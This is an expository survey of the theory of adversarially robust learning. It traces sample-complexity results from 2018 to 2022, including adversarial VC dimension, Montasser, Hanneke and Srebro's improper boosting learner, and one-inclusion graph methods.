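# Omar Montasser's results and the theory of adversarially robust learning

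## The learning problem and the first bounds of 2018

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose inputs someone tampers with. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives two standard examples, imperceptible noise added to an image and small stickers on a traffic sign that fool a self-driving car. Both are evasion attacks, which alter inputs at test time, after the classifier has been trained on clean data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. The theory concerns how many training examples a learner needs to find a classifier that withstands evasion attacks. Several of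 its main results were proved by Omar Montasser, who received his doctorate from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Yale.

Inputs x carry a label y, either +1 or −1. A perturbation map U assigns to each x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. Often U(x) holds every z that differs from x by at most r in each coordinate, the ℓ∞ ball of radius r. The robust risk of a classifier f, for examples drawn from a distribution P, is

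R_U(f) = Pr over (x, y) from P [ f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

If U(x) contains only x itself, this is the ordinary error rate.

The learner receives n independent examples from P and is judged against a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers fixed in advance. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) extends PAC (probably approximately correct) learning to this setting by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust risk be at most ε above the best in the class. The requirement is distribution-free, meaning that the same n must work for every P. The smallest such n is the sample complexity. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust risk; the agnostic setting does not assume this.

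In ordinary learning, without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d is finite, and then it is enough to pick the member with the fewest training errors. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces, for example, label points +1 on one side of a line or hyperplane and −1 on the other. In the plane, they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. In p dimensions, the VC dimension of halfspaces is p + 1.

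Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) picks the member of the hypothesis class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training, the main practical defence, as a heuristic version of RERM. In adversarial training, engineers search for a damaging perturbation of each training input and fit the network to the perturbed inputs. RERM is a proper learner because its output always belongs to the class, whereas an improper learner may output any predictor, such as a majority vote of several members.

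Uniform convergence is the classical explanation for why few robust errors in training should mean few on new data. Suppose n is so large that training risk and true risk differ by at most ε/2 for all classifiers in the class at once. Then the true risk of the RERM output is at most ε/2 above its training risk. Its training risk is no higher than that of the best classifier in the class, which is at most ε/2 above that classifier's true risk. The true risk of the RERM output therefore exceeds that of the best classifier by at most ε. How large n must be depends on the VC dimension v of the robust loss class, which contains, for each classifier f, the function that sends (x, y) to 1 if f errs somewhere on U(x) and to 0 otherwise. The textbook rate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates, is a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/ε².

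Without an adversary, v equals d, but nobody had a general reason to expect this to hold with one. The bounds of 2018 were attempts to control v or a substitute for it. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour did so for finite perturbation sets.

### Halfspaces keep their dimension

Daniel Cullina, Arjun Nitin Bhagoji and Prateek Mittal analyzed v directly in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (June 2018). They used the corrupted hypothesis, a version of f with three outputs. At x it outputs +1 if f outputs +1 on all of U(x), −1 if f outputs −1 on all of U(x), and a third symbol otherwise. The third symbol counts as an error whatever the true label, because the adversary can always pick a z in U(x) that f labels incorrectly.

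This removes the adversary from the problem, because the corrupted hypothesis makes an ordinary error on (x, y) exactly when f makes a robust one. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted hypotheses can produce every pattern of errors and non-errors, and it equals v. The standard theorems then apply, so RERM succeeds with order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

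For halfspaces, v is as small as one could hope. A halfspace gives x the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b and predicts its sign. The margin m = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) is positive when the prediction is right. An adversary who can move x by at most r in some norm can lower m by up to t, which is r times the dual norm of w. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The halfspace is robustly correct when m exceeds t, so the corrupted halfspace has two parallel boundaries, with a strip between them where it is always wrong.

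Leaving ties aside, such strips cannot produce every error pattern on p + 2 examples. The margins are linear in p + 1 numbers, the weights and b, so p + 2 margins satisfy a fixed relation a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … = 0 for every halfspace. The coefficients are not all zero, and flipping all the signs if necessary makes their sum at least zero. Suppose a halfspace is robustly correct on the examples with positive coefficients and robustly wrong on the rest. Then every margin with a positive coefficient exceeds t and every other margin is at most t, so the left side is strictly larger than t(a₁ + a₂ + …), which is at least zero, contradicting the relation. Every pattern is possible on p + 1 examples placed at the corners of a large enough simplex.

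The adversarial VC dimension is therefore p + 1, the same as without an adversary. This means that on the order of p examples still suffice to learn a halfspace when there is a test-time adversary, which settled a question that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had left open two months earlier in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) accordingly gives the agnostic sample complexities with and without an adversary as essentially equal.

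Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, tried to extend this to networks whose neurons output only a sign. Each neuron is a halfspace, so they multiplied the numbers of possible labelings across neurons and layers. For a network with E connections, this gave a bound of order E log E, the same as the known bound without an adversary. The argument is weak where it corrupts the first-layer neurons one by one, because the adversary must choose a single z that all of them receive, and it may not be able to flip together all the neurons it can flip separately.

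Halfspaces are a favorable case. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal also showed that the adversarial VC dimension v can be smaller or larger than the ordinary VC dimension d. For example, if the adversary may replace any input with any other, only constant classifiers can be robustly correct, so v is at most 1 regardless of d. The problem is that v can also be much larger than d, since some classes have VC dimension 1 but an arbitrarily large adversarial VC dimension.

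Montasser and colleagues start with k inputs x₁, …, x_k whose perturbation sets do not overlap, and build one classifier for each string of k bits. For each position i where the string has a 1, the classifier answers −1 at one point in U(x_i), chosen so that no other classifier answers −1 there. It answers +1 everywhere else. Labeling two points in all four ways would require two different classifiers that both answer −1 on the first point. No such pair exists, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But on the examples (x₁, +1), …, (x_k, +1), each classifier makes robust errors exactly where its string has a 1. All 2^k error patterns therefore occur, so v is at least k.

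For such a class the bound of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal is useless, but learning may still be possible. The examples that drove v up are all positive, and the classifier for the all-zero string predicts +1 everywhere, so a learner could return it without seeing any data and never err on them. A large v does show that some classifiers in the class may look robust on the training set and turn out not to be. This is a problem for RERM and, on some classes, for every proper learner, as the 2019 paper later proved.

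### What a single distribution can cost

Experiments in 2018 looked much worse than the halfspace result. Schmidt and colleagues ran adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour images. Their network classified all the training images correctly, even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the failure to generalize was mostly in robustness. In a similar experiment, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report robust accuracy of about 96% in training and the same 47% on test images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues found robust test accuracy of around 90% and only a small gap between training and test accuracy.

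Schmidt and colleagues studied whether a shortage of data alone could produce the CIFAR10 gap, using a model simple enough to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is drawn from a spherical Gaussian centred at yθ. Here θ is an unknown p-dimensional vector of norm √p, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ = c·p^(1/4) for a small constant c. When p is large, the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal, but the p coordinates together carry enough signal to predict the label. Ordinary learning needs only one training example (x, y). With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error of at most 1%, because its margin on a new example averages about p with a standard deviation of only about c²p.

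If the adversary shifts every coordinate by r, the margin drops by r times the sum of the absolute weights. When w is the average of yx over n examples, each weight has noise of about σ/√n, so the drop is about r·p·σ/√n. This is smaller than the signal p only if n is at least of order r²√p. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for r up to 1/4. Against a very weak adversary, with r below p^(−1/4)/4, a single example is still enough.

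The converse is the stronger theorem because it covers every learning algorithm, linear or not, with any amount of computing power. If n is below a constant times r²√p / log p, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/p)/2, which is nearly the error of random guessing. The proof draws θ at random from a Gaussian. Given the n training examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian around some centre, and a new negative input follows the same Gaussian around minus that centre. With few examples, the centre is close to zero in every coordinate; its largest entry is of order √(n log p)/σ. Once that entry is below r, the adversary can subtract the centre from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The adversary uses one fixed shift per class, so it does not need to know the classifier.

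For constant r, ordinary learning needs one example here, and robust learning needs at least about √p / log p. To separate the effect of the adversary from that of the Gaussian data, Schmidt and colleagues also studied a Bernoulli model. In this model θ is a vector of signs, and every coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order p^(−1/4). One example again suffices for ordinary learning. Robust learning with linear classifiers again needs more examples, by a factor of about √p up to a logarithm when r is comparable to τ. But a learner can first round every coordinate to its sign, which undoes any ℓ∞ attack with r below 1, and then one example is enough for robust learning too. Two distributions that need the same number of examples for ordinary learning can therefore differ by a factor of roughly √p in the number they need for robust learning.

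The image experiments partly fit this picture. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer to the network sharply reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On CIFAR10 the same layer made no noticeable difference. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR10 is too small to show such a plateau, so the original 47% has no firm explanation. Schmidt and colleagues only postulated that sample complexity accounts for at least part of it.

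The Gaussian lower bound is consistent with the halfspace theorem, even though the best robust classifier in the Gaussian model is a halfspace. By that theorem, the adversary does not increase the PAC bound for halfspaces, but a PAC bound is about the worst distribution. Some distributions are so hard that learning a halfspace takes order p examples even without an adversary (at fixed ε). The Gaussian mixture is an easy distribution, and the adversary makes it harder, but not as hard as the worst. At p = 10,000, ignoring constants, ordinary learning on the mixture takes 1 example and robust learning takes between 11 (√p / log p) and 100, while the distribution-free figure is 10,001 (p + 1) with or without an adversary.

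Montasser and colleagues preferred the distribution-free question because even ordinary learning lacks a neat characterization for one fixed distribution. In that setting, uniform convergence is not necessary, and minimizing training error is not always optimal.

### Weights with small norm

Yin and colleagues objected that the halfspace theorem does nothing to explain the gap seen in practice. VC dimension takes no account of how large the weights are. They turned to Rademacher complexity, which does. For a class F of real-valued functions and inputs x₁, …, x_n it is

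Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ sup over f in F of s₁f(x₁) + … + s_n f(x_n) ],

where the s_i are independent random signs. It measures how well the class can match pure noise. For losses between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class has a true risk of at most its training risk plus 2B·Rad(loss class) plus 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). This too is uniform convergence, with a different yardstick.

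For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack they found the price almost exactly. Let the weights satisfy ‖w‖_a ≤ W in some ℓ_a norm, and let q be the dual exponent, so that 1/a + 1/q = 1. Write Rad for the complexity without an adversary and Rad′ for the complexity of the worst-case margins. Then, for a universal constant c between 0 and 1,

max{ Rad, c·r·W·p^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad′ ≤ Rad + r·W·p^(1/q)/√n.

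The extra term arises because the attack subtracts r‖w‖₁ from every margin, and W·p^(1/q) is the largest ℓ1 norm that the constraint allows. The subtracted amounts mostly cancel when multiplied by random signs and summed over n examples, which leaves a factor of √n before the division by n. For the lower bound, Yin and colleagues flip all the signs, average the two expressions and apply the triangle inequality.

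Under the common ℓ2 constraint, the extra term is rW√(p/n), and keeping it below ε requires on the order of r²W²p/ε² examples. Under an ℓ1 constraint, q is infinite, so p^(1/q) equals 1 and the dependence on p disappears. Tests on MNIST were consistent with these bounds. With linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights narrowed the gap between training and test error under attack. When Yin and colleagues resized the images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's ℓ2 norm fixed, the gap grew with the number of pixels.

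Yin and colleagues' lower bound on Rademacher complexity limits uniform convergence, but a learner may succeed without uniform convergence. They acknowledge that their result is not a lower bound on generalization error.

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because computing the robust loss at even one example means maximizing a non-concave function. Under a bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms, the complexity of the worst-case margins again contains a term of order r√(p/n), whereas known bounds for networks without an adversary grow only logarithmically with dimension. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output the larger of their input and zero), Yin and colleagues replaced the robust loss with a surrogate that a computer can evaluate and that is never smaller than the true robust error. It builds on a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt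 and Liang, an optimization problem whose solution overestimates the damage an attack can do. The surrogate subtracts this overestimate from the network's margin and applies a ramp function to the result. The ramp equals 1 for values up to 0, then falls linearly to 0 at a chosen threshold γ.

In the resulting generalization bound, the term due to the attack is 2·r·b₁·b₂/(γ√n), where b₁ bounds the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights and b₂ bounds a norm of the second layer's. This term contains no power of p, and the rest of the bound depends on dimension only through a logarithm. An experiment with a four-layer network on MNIST also showed a smaller gap under an ℓ1 penalty, but it is only suggestive because it used ordinary adversarial training and more layers than the theorem covers. Although a low value of the surrogate guarantees robustness, a high value may only mean that the relaxation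 is loose.

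## 2019: finite VC dimension suffices, but only for improper learners

The 2018 bounds rely on uniform convergence, which guarantees that RERM works. Montasser and colleagues asked whether robust learning is possible when uniform convergence fails. In a paper presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in June 2019, they constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it receives. They also gave an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map.

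### A class that defeats every proper learner

The proof of the negative theorem reuses the bit-string classifiers, whose VC dimension is at most 1. All the inputs x₁, x₂, … have the label +1. A classifier fails on x_i when its string has a 1 in position i, because it then assigns −1 to a point of U(x_i) that every other classifier labels +1.

For a learner with n examples, Montasser and colleagues took 3n inputs and kept only the strings with exactly n ones, so every classifier fails on n inputs. This excludes the all-zero string, whose classifier never errs. The data distribution is uniform over 2n of the inputs. The one classifier whose failures all lie outside the distribution has zero robust risk, but the learner does not know which 2n inputs the distribution covers.

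With n = 2 there are six inputs and 15 classifiers, each of which fails on a different pair of inputs. The distribution covers four inputs, chosen at random. Suppose the learner sees x₁ and x₂ and picks a classifier that is robust on both. Its two failures lie among x₃, x₄, x₅ and x₆. Two of these four inputs belong to the distribution, but the learner can't tell which from the sample, so each failure falls inside the distribution with probability 1/2. The classifier therefore fails on an average of one of the distribution's four inputs, and its expected robust risk is 1/4. The risk is 0 with probability 1/6, 1/4 with probability 2/3, and 1/2 with probability 1/6. A classifier that fails on x₁ or x₂ does worse on average, because those inputs are certain to be in the distribution. If both draws give the same input, the best achievable average rises to 3/10.

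For general n, the sample misses at least half of the distribution's inputs, and the same reasoning gives an expected robust risk of at least 1/4, averaged over the possible distributions. At least one distribution must therefore have an expected robust risk of at least 1/4. Since the risk never exceeds 1, it must be above 1/8 on that distribution with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7, which is how Montasser and colleagues state the result. This bound is loose. In the six-input case with two distinct examples, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability 5/6.

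Yet a majority vote of any three distinct classifiers from the six-input class makes no errors. No two classifiers share a private point, so at most one of the three classifiers outputs −1 at any perturbation, and the majority vote is always +1. This constant classifier is not in the class, and proper learners fail here only because they must return a member of the class.

So far, each sample size n has its own class. To build a single class that defeats proper learners at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues placed these classes on separate groups of inputs and had each classifier output −1 outside its own group. Choosing a classifier from the wrong group does not help the learner, since that classifier fails on every example. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1. The result holds even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls of fixed radius. Minimizing a surrogate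 loss instead of the number of robust errors does not help either, as long as the learner's output stays in the class.

### How a vote learns any class of finite VC dimension

A majority vote is easy to use when no two classifiers err at the same point. In other classes the errors may overlap, and the learner has to choose its voters so that most of them are right at every perturbation of every training input. Montasser and colleagues adapted a method that Moran and Yehudayoff published in 2016 for learning without an adversary. The argument below is for the realizable setting.

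The learner first builds a pool of candidate voters by running RERM on every subset of s training examples, so the pool holds at most (en/s)^s classifiers. The number s is of order d and comes from ordinary PAC theory. It is large enough that, for any distribution over labelled points that some classifier in the class fits perfectly, there are s points such that every classifier in the class that is right on all of them has an ordinary error below 1/3.

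Next the learner inflates the training set, replacing each example (x, y) with all the pairs (z, y) for z in U(x). A predictor is robust on the training set exactly when it makes no ordinary error on the inflated set. This turns the robust learning problem into an ordinary one, but the inflated set may be infinite, and boosting requires a finite set.

Many of the inflated points are interchangeable, however. If the same pool classifiers are right at two points, any vote among pool classifiers does equally well at both, so the learner needs to keep only one. How many points remain depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension when points and classifiers swap roles, or the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. For example, two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of answers from two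 halfspaces. Three lines make at most seven regions, but three halfspaces have eight possible patterns. So d* is 2 for halfspaces in the plane, and p in p dimensions. Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Some classes reach this maximum, though Montasser notes that d* is only polynomial in d for feed-forward networks of threshold units.

By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label N points in at most (eN/v)^v ways. Here the pool classifiers are the N points and v is d*, so after some simplification, the reduced set has at most (e²n/d)^(d·d*) points. This bound is huge, but the rest of the proof uses only its logarithm, which is of order d·d*·log(n/d).

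The central step shows that for any weighting of the reduced set, some pool classifier has a weighted error below 1/3. By the choice of s, the set contains s points such that every classifier in the class that is right on all of them has a weighted error below 1/3. These s points are perturbations of at most s training examples. Running RERM on those examples returns a pool classifier that is right on all their perturbations, including the s points. This classifier may still be wrong somewhere in U(x) for most other training inputs x, but the proof only needs it to be right on more than two thirds of the individual points, by weight.

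Boosting combines these weak classifiers into a majority vote. The learner starts with equal weights on the points of the reduced set, picks a pool classifier with weighted error below 1/3, raises the weights of the points it gets wrong relative to the rest, and repeats. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the size of the reduced set, at each point in that set at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct. The same then holds at every perturbation of every training input, so the majority vote has zero robust error on the training set.

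That says nothing yet about new data, and here the proof uses sample compression instead of uniform convergence over the robust loss class. Suppose that m of the n training examples determine a predictor, through a rule fixed in advance, and that this predictor makes no robust error on any of the n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most

(m·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − m).

To see why, we can fix the positions of the m examples in the sample. The other n − m examples are then fresh data for the predictor, so if its robust risk exceeds ε, it makes no errors on them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−m). There are at most n^m ways to choose the positions, and summing the probabilities over these choices gives the bound. The argument works for any loss that is 0 or 1 on each example, including the robust loss. It doesn't use the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which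 was infinite in the negative theorem.

Each voter is the output of RERM on s examples, so the examples behind all the voters determine the vote. Counting them gives m of order d²·d*·log(n/d). The learner can reduce this by thinning the vote. If it draws a random selection of the voters, of order d* in number, the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at all points at once. This is uniform convergence after all, but with inputs and classifiers in swapped roles, so that d* governs it. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority remains right everywhere. Now m is only of order d·d*, and the sample complexity in the realizable setting is at most a constant times

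(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

Assouad's inequality bounds this by 2^(O(d))·(1/ε)·log(1/ε), plus the same term in δ. Every class of finite VC dimension is therefore robustly learnable under any perturbation map, but the sample bound can be large. At d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, so d·d* can reach 20,470. Even for halfspaces, d·d* is about p², whereas RERM alone needs only order p examples, by the earlier theorem on the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces.

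Computation is far worse, because the learner calls RERM on the order of n^d times, and boosting takes time and space of order n^(d·d*). With n = 1,000 and d = 3, n^d is already a billion. Montasser and colleagues conceded that their rule might not be practical.

For the agnostic setting, they adapted a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff published in 2016. The learner uses RERM to find the largest part of the training set on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. It then boosts the realizable learner on that part, running it with ε = δ = 1/3 as a weak learner. This time boosting assigns weights to whole examples, and a voter counts as right on x only if it is right on all of U(x). When more than half of the voters are right on all of U(x), so is the majority vote. The final vote therefore makes no more robust errors on the training set than the best classifier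 in the class, and an agnostic version of the compression bound extends this guarantee to new data. The sample complexity is d·d*/ε² up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of order log(1/δ)/ε². Both upper bounds extend to more than two labels, with the graph dimension, a multiclass analogue of the VC dimension, in place of d.

### At most k perturbations per input

The closest precursor of this work dealt with adversaries who have only k choices for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, first circulated in October 2018, treated the problem as a zero-sum game between learner and adversary. They built on an algorithm by Feige, Mansour and Schapire that simulates the game on the training data, using an ordinary error-minimizing subroutine. The earlier analysis covered only finite hypothesis classes and required on the order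 of log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴ examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers. Attias and colleagues replaced this with

(k·log(k)·d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which also covers infinite classes. The journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), has a slightly larger logarithmic factor, with k·d·log^(3/2+α)(k·d) in place of k·log(k)·d, for any α > 0.

Their learner is improper only to save computation. The proof uses uniform convergence over mixtures of classifiers, so the guarantee also holds for RERM. Montasser and colleagues improved the dependence on k with their compression argument. When each input has at most k perturbations, the inflated set has at most nk points, and boosting needs only about log(nk) rounds. The sample complexity is then d·log(k)/ε in the realizable setting and d·log(k)/ε² in the agnostic one, up to further logarithmic factors. At k = 1,024,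 with logarithms to base 2, the factor that depends on k falls from 10,240 to 10.

Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner's sample complexity could also depend on k only through a power of log k. A short counting argument shows that RERM's can. On m examples, the adversary has at most mk inputs to choose from, and by Sauer's lemma the class can label them in at most (emk/d)^d ways. Each labeling determines the pattern of robust errors, so all 2^m patterns can occur only if m is at most of order d·log k. The VC dimension of the robust loss class therefore has the same bound. Montasser credits Attias and colleagues with the resulting sample complexity in the realizable case, about d·log(k)/ε with a single RERM call.

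Proper learners cannot avoid the log k factor in general. In the private-set class on 3n inputs, each U(x_i) must contain a private point for every classifier that fails on x_i. With six inputs, five classifiers fail on each x_i, so k = 6 is enough, counting x_i itself. The number of such classifiers grows exponentially with n, so sets of size k allow an n of order log k, and no proper learner succeeds with that few examples. The class has VC dimension 1, and the general improper bound at that dimension does not depend on k.

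### Finite VC dimension is not necessary

A class of infinite VC dimension is never learnable in ordinary learning, but it can be learnable with an adversary. For example, suppose the class contains every possible classifier on an infinite input space, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then be robustly correct, so in the realizable setting all examples have the same label, and one example is enough to identify the correct classifier.

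So a measure of robust learnability must depend on U as well as the class. A natural candidate is the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls, this number equals the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of how many points a class can separate with a given margin. Robust learning requires the number to be finite, but Montasser and colleagues found that even a value of zero does not guarantee robust learnability.

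Their counterexample uses infinitely many pairs of balls, with the two balls in pair i touching at a single point u_i. Essentially, every classifier labels the rest of the left ball +1 and the rest of the right ball −1, and the class contains every combination of labels at the touching points. No classifier labels a left ball entirely −1 or a right ball entirely +1, so the candidate measure is zero. Suppose the data contain, from each pair, either the centre of the left ball with label +1 or the centre of the right ball with label −1. A robust predictor must label u_i +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The learner can only guess this label for pairs missing from the sample, and no finite sample includes enough of the infinitely many pairs.

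The robust shattering dimension measures this difficulty. A class robustly shatters points u₁, …, u_m if each u_i lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs, z_i⁺ and z_i⁻, and for every choice of signs y₁, …, y_m, some classifier in the class answers +1 on all of U(z_i⁺) whenever y_i = +1 and −1 on all of U(z_i⁻) whenever y_i = −1. The robust shattering dimension D is the largest number of points the class robustly shatters. It is at most the VC dimension d, because a class that robustly shatters a set of points also labels those points in every possible way.

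Every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (D + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. To prove the D/ε term, Montasser and colleagues put probability 1 − 8ε on the first pair (z₁⁺, z₁⁻), spread the remaining 8ε over the others, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member appears in the data. A learner with too few examples misses at least half of the rare pairs and has to guess how to label their shared points. The gap between the lower bound, D, and the upper bound, which is exponential in d, remained wide. In the case of the all-powerful adversary, the upper bound is infinite although one example is enough.

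### The questions of 2019

Montasser and colleagues asked first whether the sample complexity could be linear in d. They thought progress on an old open problem in sample compression might help. The problem is whether every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps only about d examples. They also recommended trying improper methods such as bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Montasser used bagging to prove a linear rate in August 2026. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the agnostic bound.

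Montasser and colleagues also asked whether a learner could use a number of RERM calls polynomial in n, d and d*, or even in n and d alone, without needing many more examples. They wondered whether a different subroutine would help, such as one that takes a finite set of classifiers and finds an example that as many of them as possible classify correctly.

It was also unknown which combinations of class and perturbation map are robustly learnable. A finite robust shattering dimension is necessary, but whether it is sufficient was still open.

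The private-set class exists only to prove a theorem, and nobody had shown a comparable gap between proper and improper learners for a neural network architecture that engineers use. If such a gap exists, adversarial training of a single network could fail where a vote of several networks would succeed. The most ambitious question was whether every class that a computer can learn efficiently without an adversary can also be learned efficiently with an adversary, which would amount to turning any ordinary learner into a robust one.

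## 2020 to 2025: characterizing learnability and relaxing the problem

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro worked on several of these questions over the next three years, starting with the last one. Bubeck and colleagues had already constructed a problem that a computer can learn efficiently without an adversary but, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, not with one. A robust learner might still need only a few calls to an ordinary learner, even if the rest of its computation is slow. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) showed that this is possible in the realizable setting when each input has at most k perturbations.

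### Robust learning from an ordinary learner

Their algorithm runs boosting at two levels. The inner level takes a small set of training examples, adds all their perturbations, and boosts the ordinary learner until a majority vote classifies them all correctly. The outer level is essentially the 2019 learner, with this inner procedure in place of the RERM it relied on. Each level takes about log(nk) rounds, so the number of calls is of order (log n + log k)², plus a term in log(1/δ). The number of examples does not depend on k and is of order d·d*²/ε up to logarithms, where d and d* now describe the set of classifiers that the ordinary learner can output. The second factor of d* appears because each classifier in the outer majority vote is now itself a majority vote.

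The number of calls must grow with k. For a suitable perturbation map, every reduction needs at least log k / log(2/ε) calls for some class and some ordinary learner, even if the learner's outputs have VC dimension 1. In the proof, the ordinary learner has a chain of classifiers ending with the correct one, and each call returns the earliest classifier whose error on the supplied data is at most ε. In every perturbation set, each classifier in the chain is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of the points its predecessor got wrong. A perturbation set of k points therefore contains a mistake until the chain has advanced about log k / log(2/ε) steps, and a reduction designed without knowledge of the chain cannot reliably skip steps.

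The larger bound is roughly the square of the smaller, and the gap can be large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the adversary can move each by up to 8 steps in either direction, k is 17^3072. Its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600, which squared is about 160 million. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because boosting keeps a weight for each of the nk perturbed points. Montasser and colleagues noted that a subroutine for sampling perturbations according to these weights would avoid listing all the points.

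Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, dropped the assumption that the learner knows the perturbation set U. They instead gave the learner a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and an example and either certifies that the classifier is robust there or returns a perturbation that it misclassifies. In this model, a class is robustly learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This means that some online learner, predicting labels one at a time and seeing the right answer after each, makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence labelled by a member of the class.

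### Learners that know too little about the adversary

The question of which classes are robustly learnable under which perturbation maps remained open until 2022. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, first showed that the 2019 learner can be far from optimal because it uses so little information about the adversary. They called a learner local if it has access to the whole hypothesis class but only to the perturbation map U's values on its training inputs. The 2019 learner and adversarial training are both local. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over random perturbations of it, is not local because it uses the input's perturbation set at prediction time.

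Their counterexample has infinitely many triples of points aᵢ, bᵢ and uᵢ. Every classifier in the class labels aᵢ +1 and bᵢ −1, and the class contains every combination of labels at the points uᵢ. For each i, the adversary can move either aᵢ or bᵢ to uᵢ, but not both. A learner that knows U, the set of moves the adversary can make, gives uᵢ the label of the point that can reach it, so it needs no data.

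A local learner can determine which input reaches uᵢ only if aᵢ or bᵢ is in its sample. Suppose a coin toss decides this for each triple, and the data are uniform over the 6n inputs aᵢ and bᵢ of 3n triples. A sample of n examples contains neither input from at least two thirds of the triples. In each of these, the learner labels uᵢ incorrectly with probability 1/2, and a wrong label makes it fail on one of the two inputs. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6. This does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because this class has infinite VC dimension.

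### The global one-inclusion graph

To build a learner that uses all of U, Montasser and colleagues extended the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 for ordinary learning. The original graph is built from n inputs, consisting of n − 1 training inputs and one test input. Its vertices are the labelings of these inputs that the class can produce, and an edge joins two labelings that differ on a single input. Haussler and colleagues showed how to direct the edges so that at most d leave any vertex. If the training labels leave two possible labelings, the learner chooses the one that the edge between them points to. Its expected error is at most d/n.

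This argument fails with an adversary because the test input is no longer a random draw like the training inputs. The graph also depends on the test input, so two perturbations of the same x can produce different graphs and predictions.

The global one-inclusion graph is the same for every test input. Its vertices are all the datasets of n labelled examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), have opposite labels and inputs that can both be perturbed to z. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and receives z cannot tell whether the original input was x or x′.

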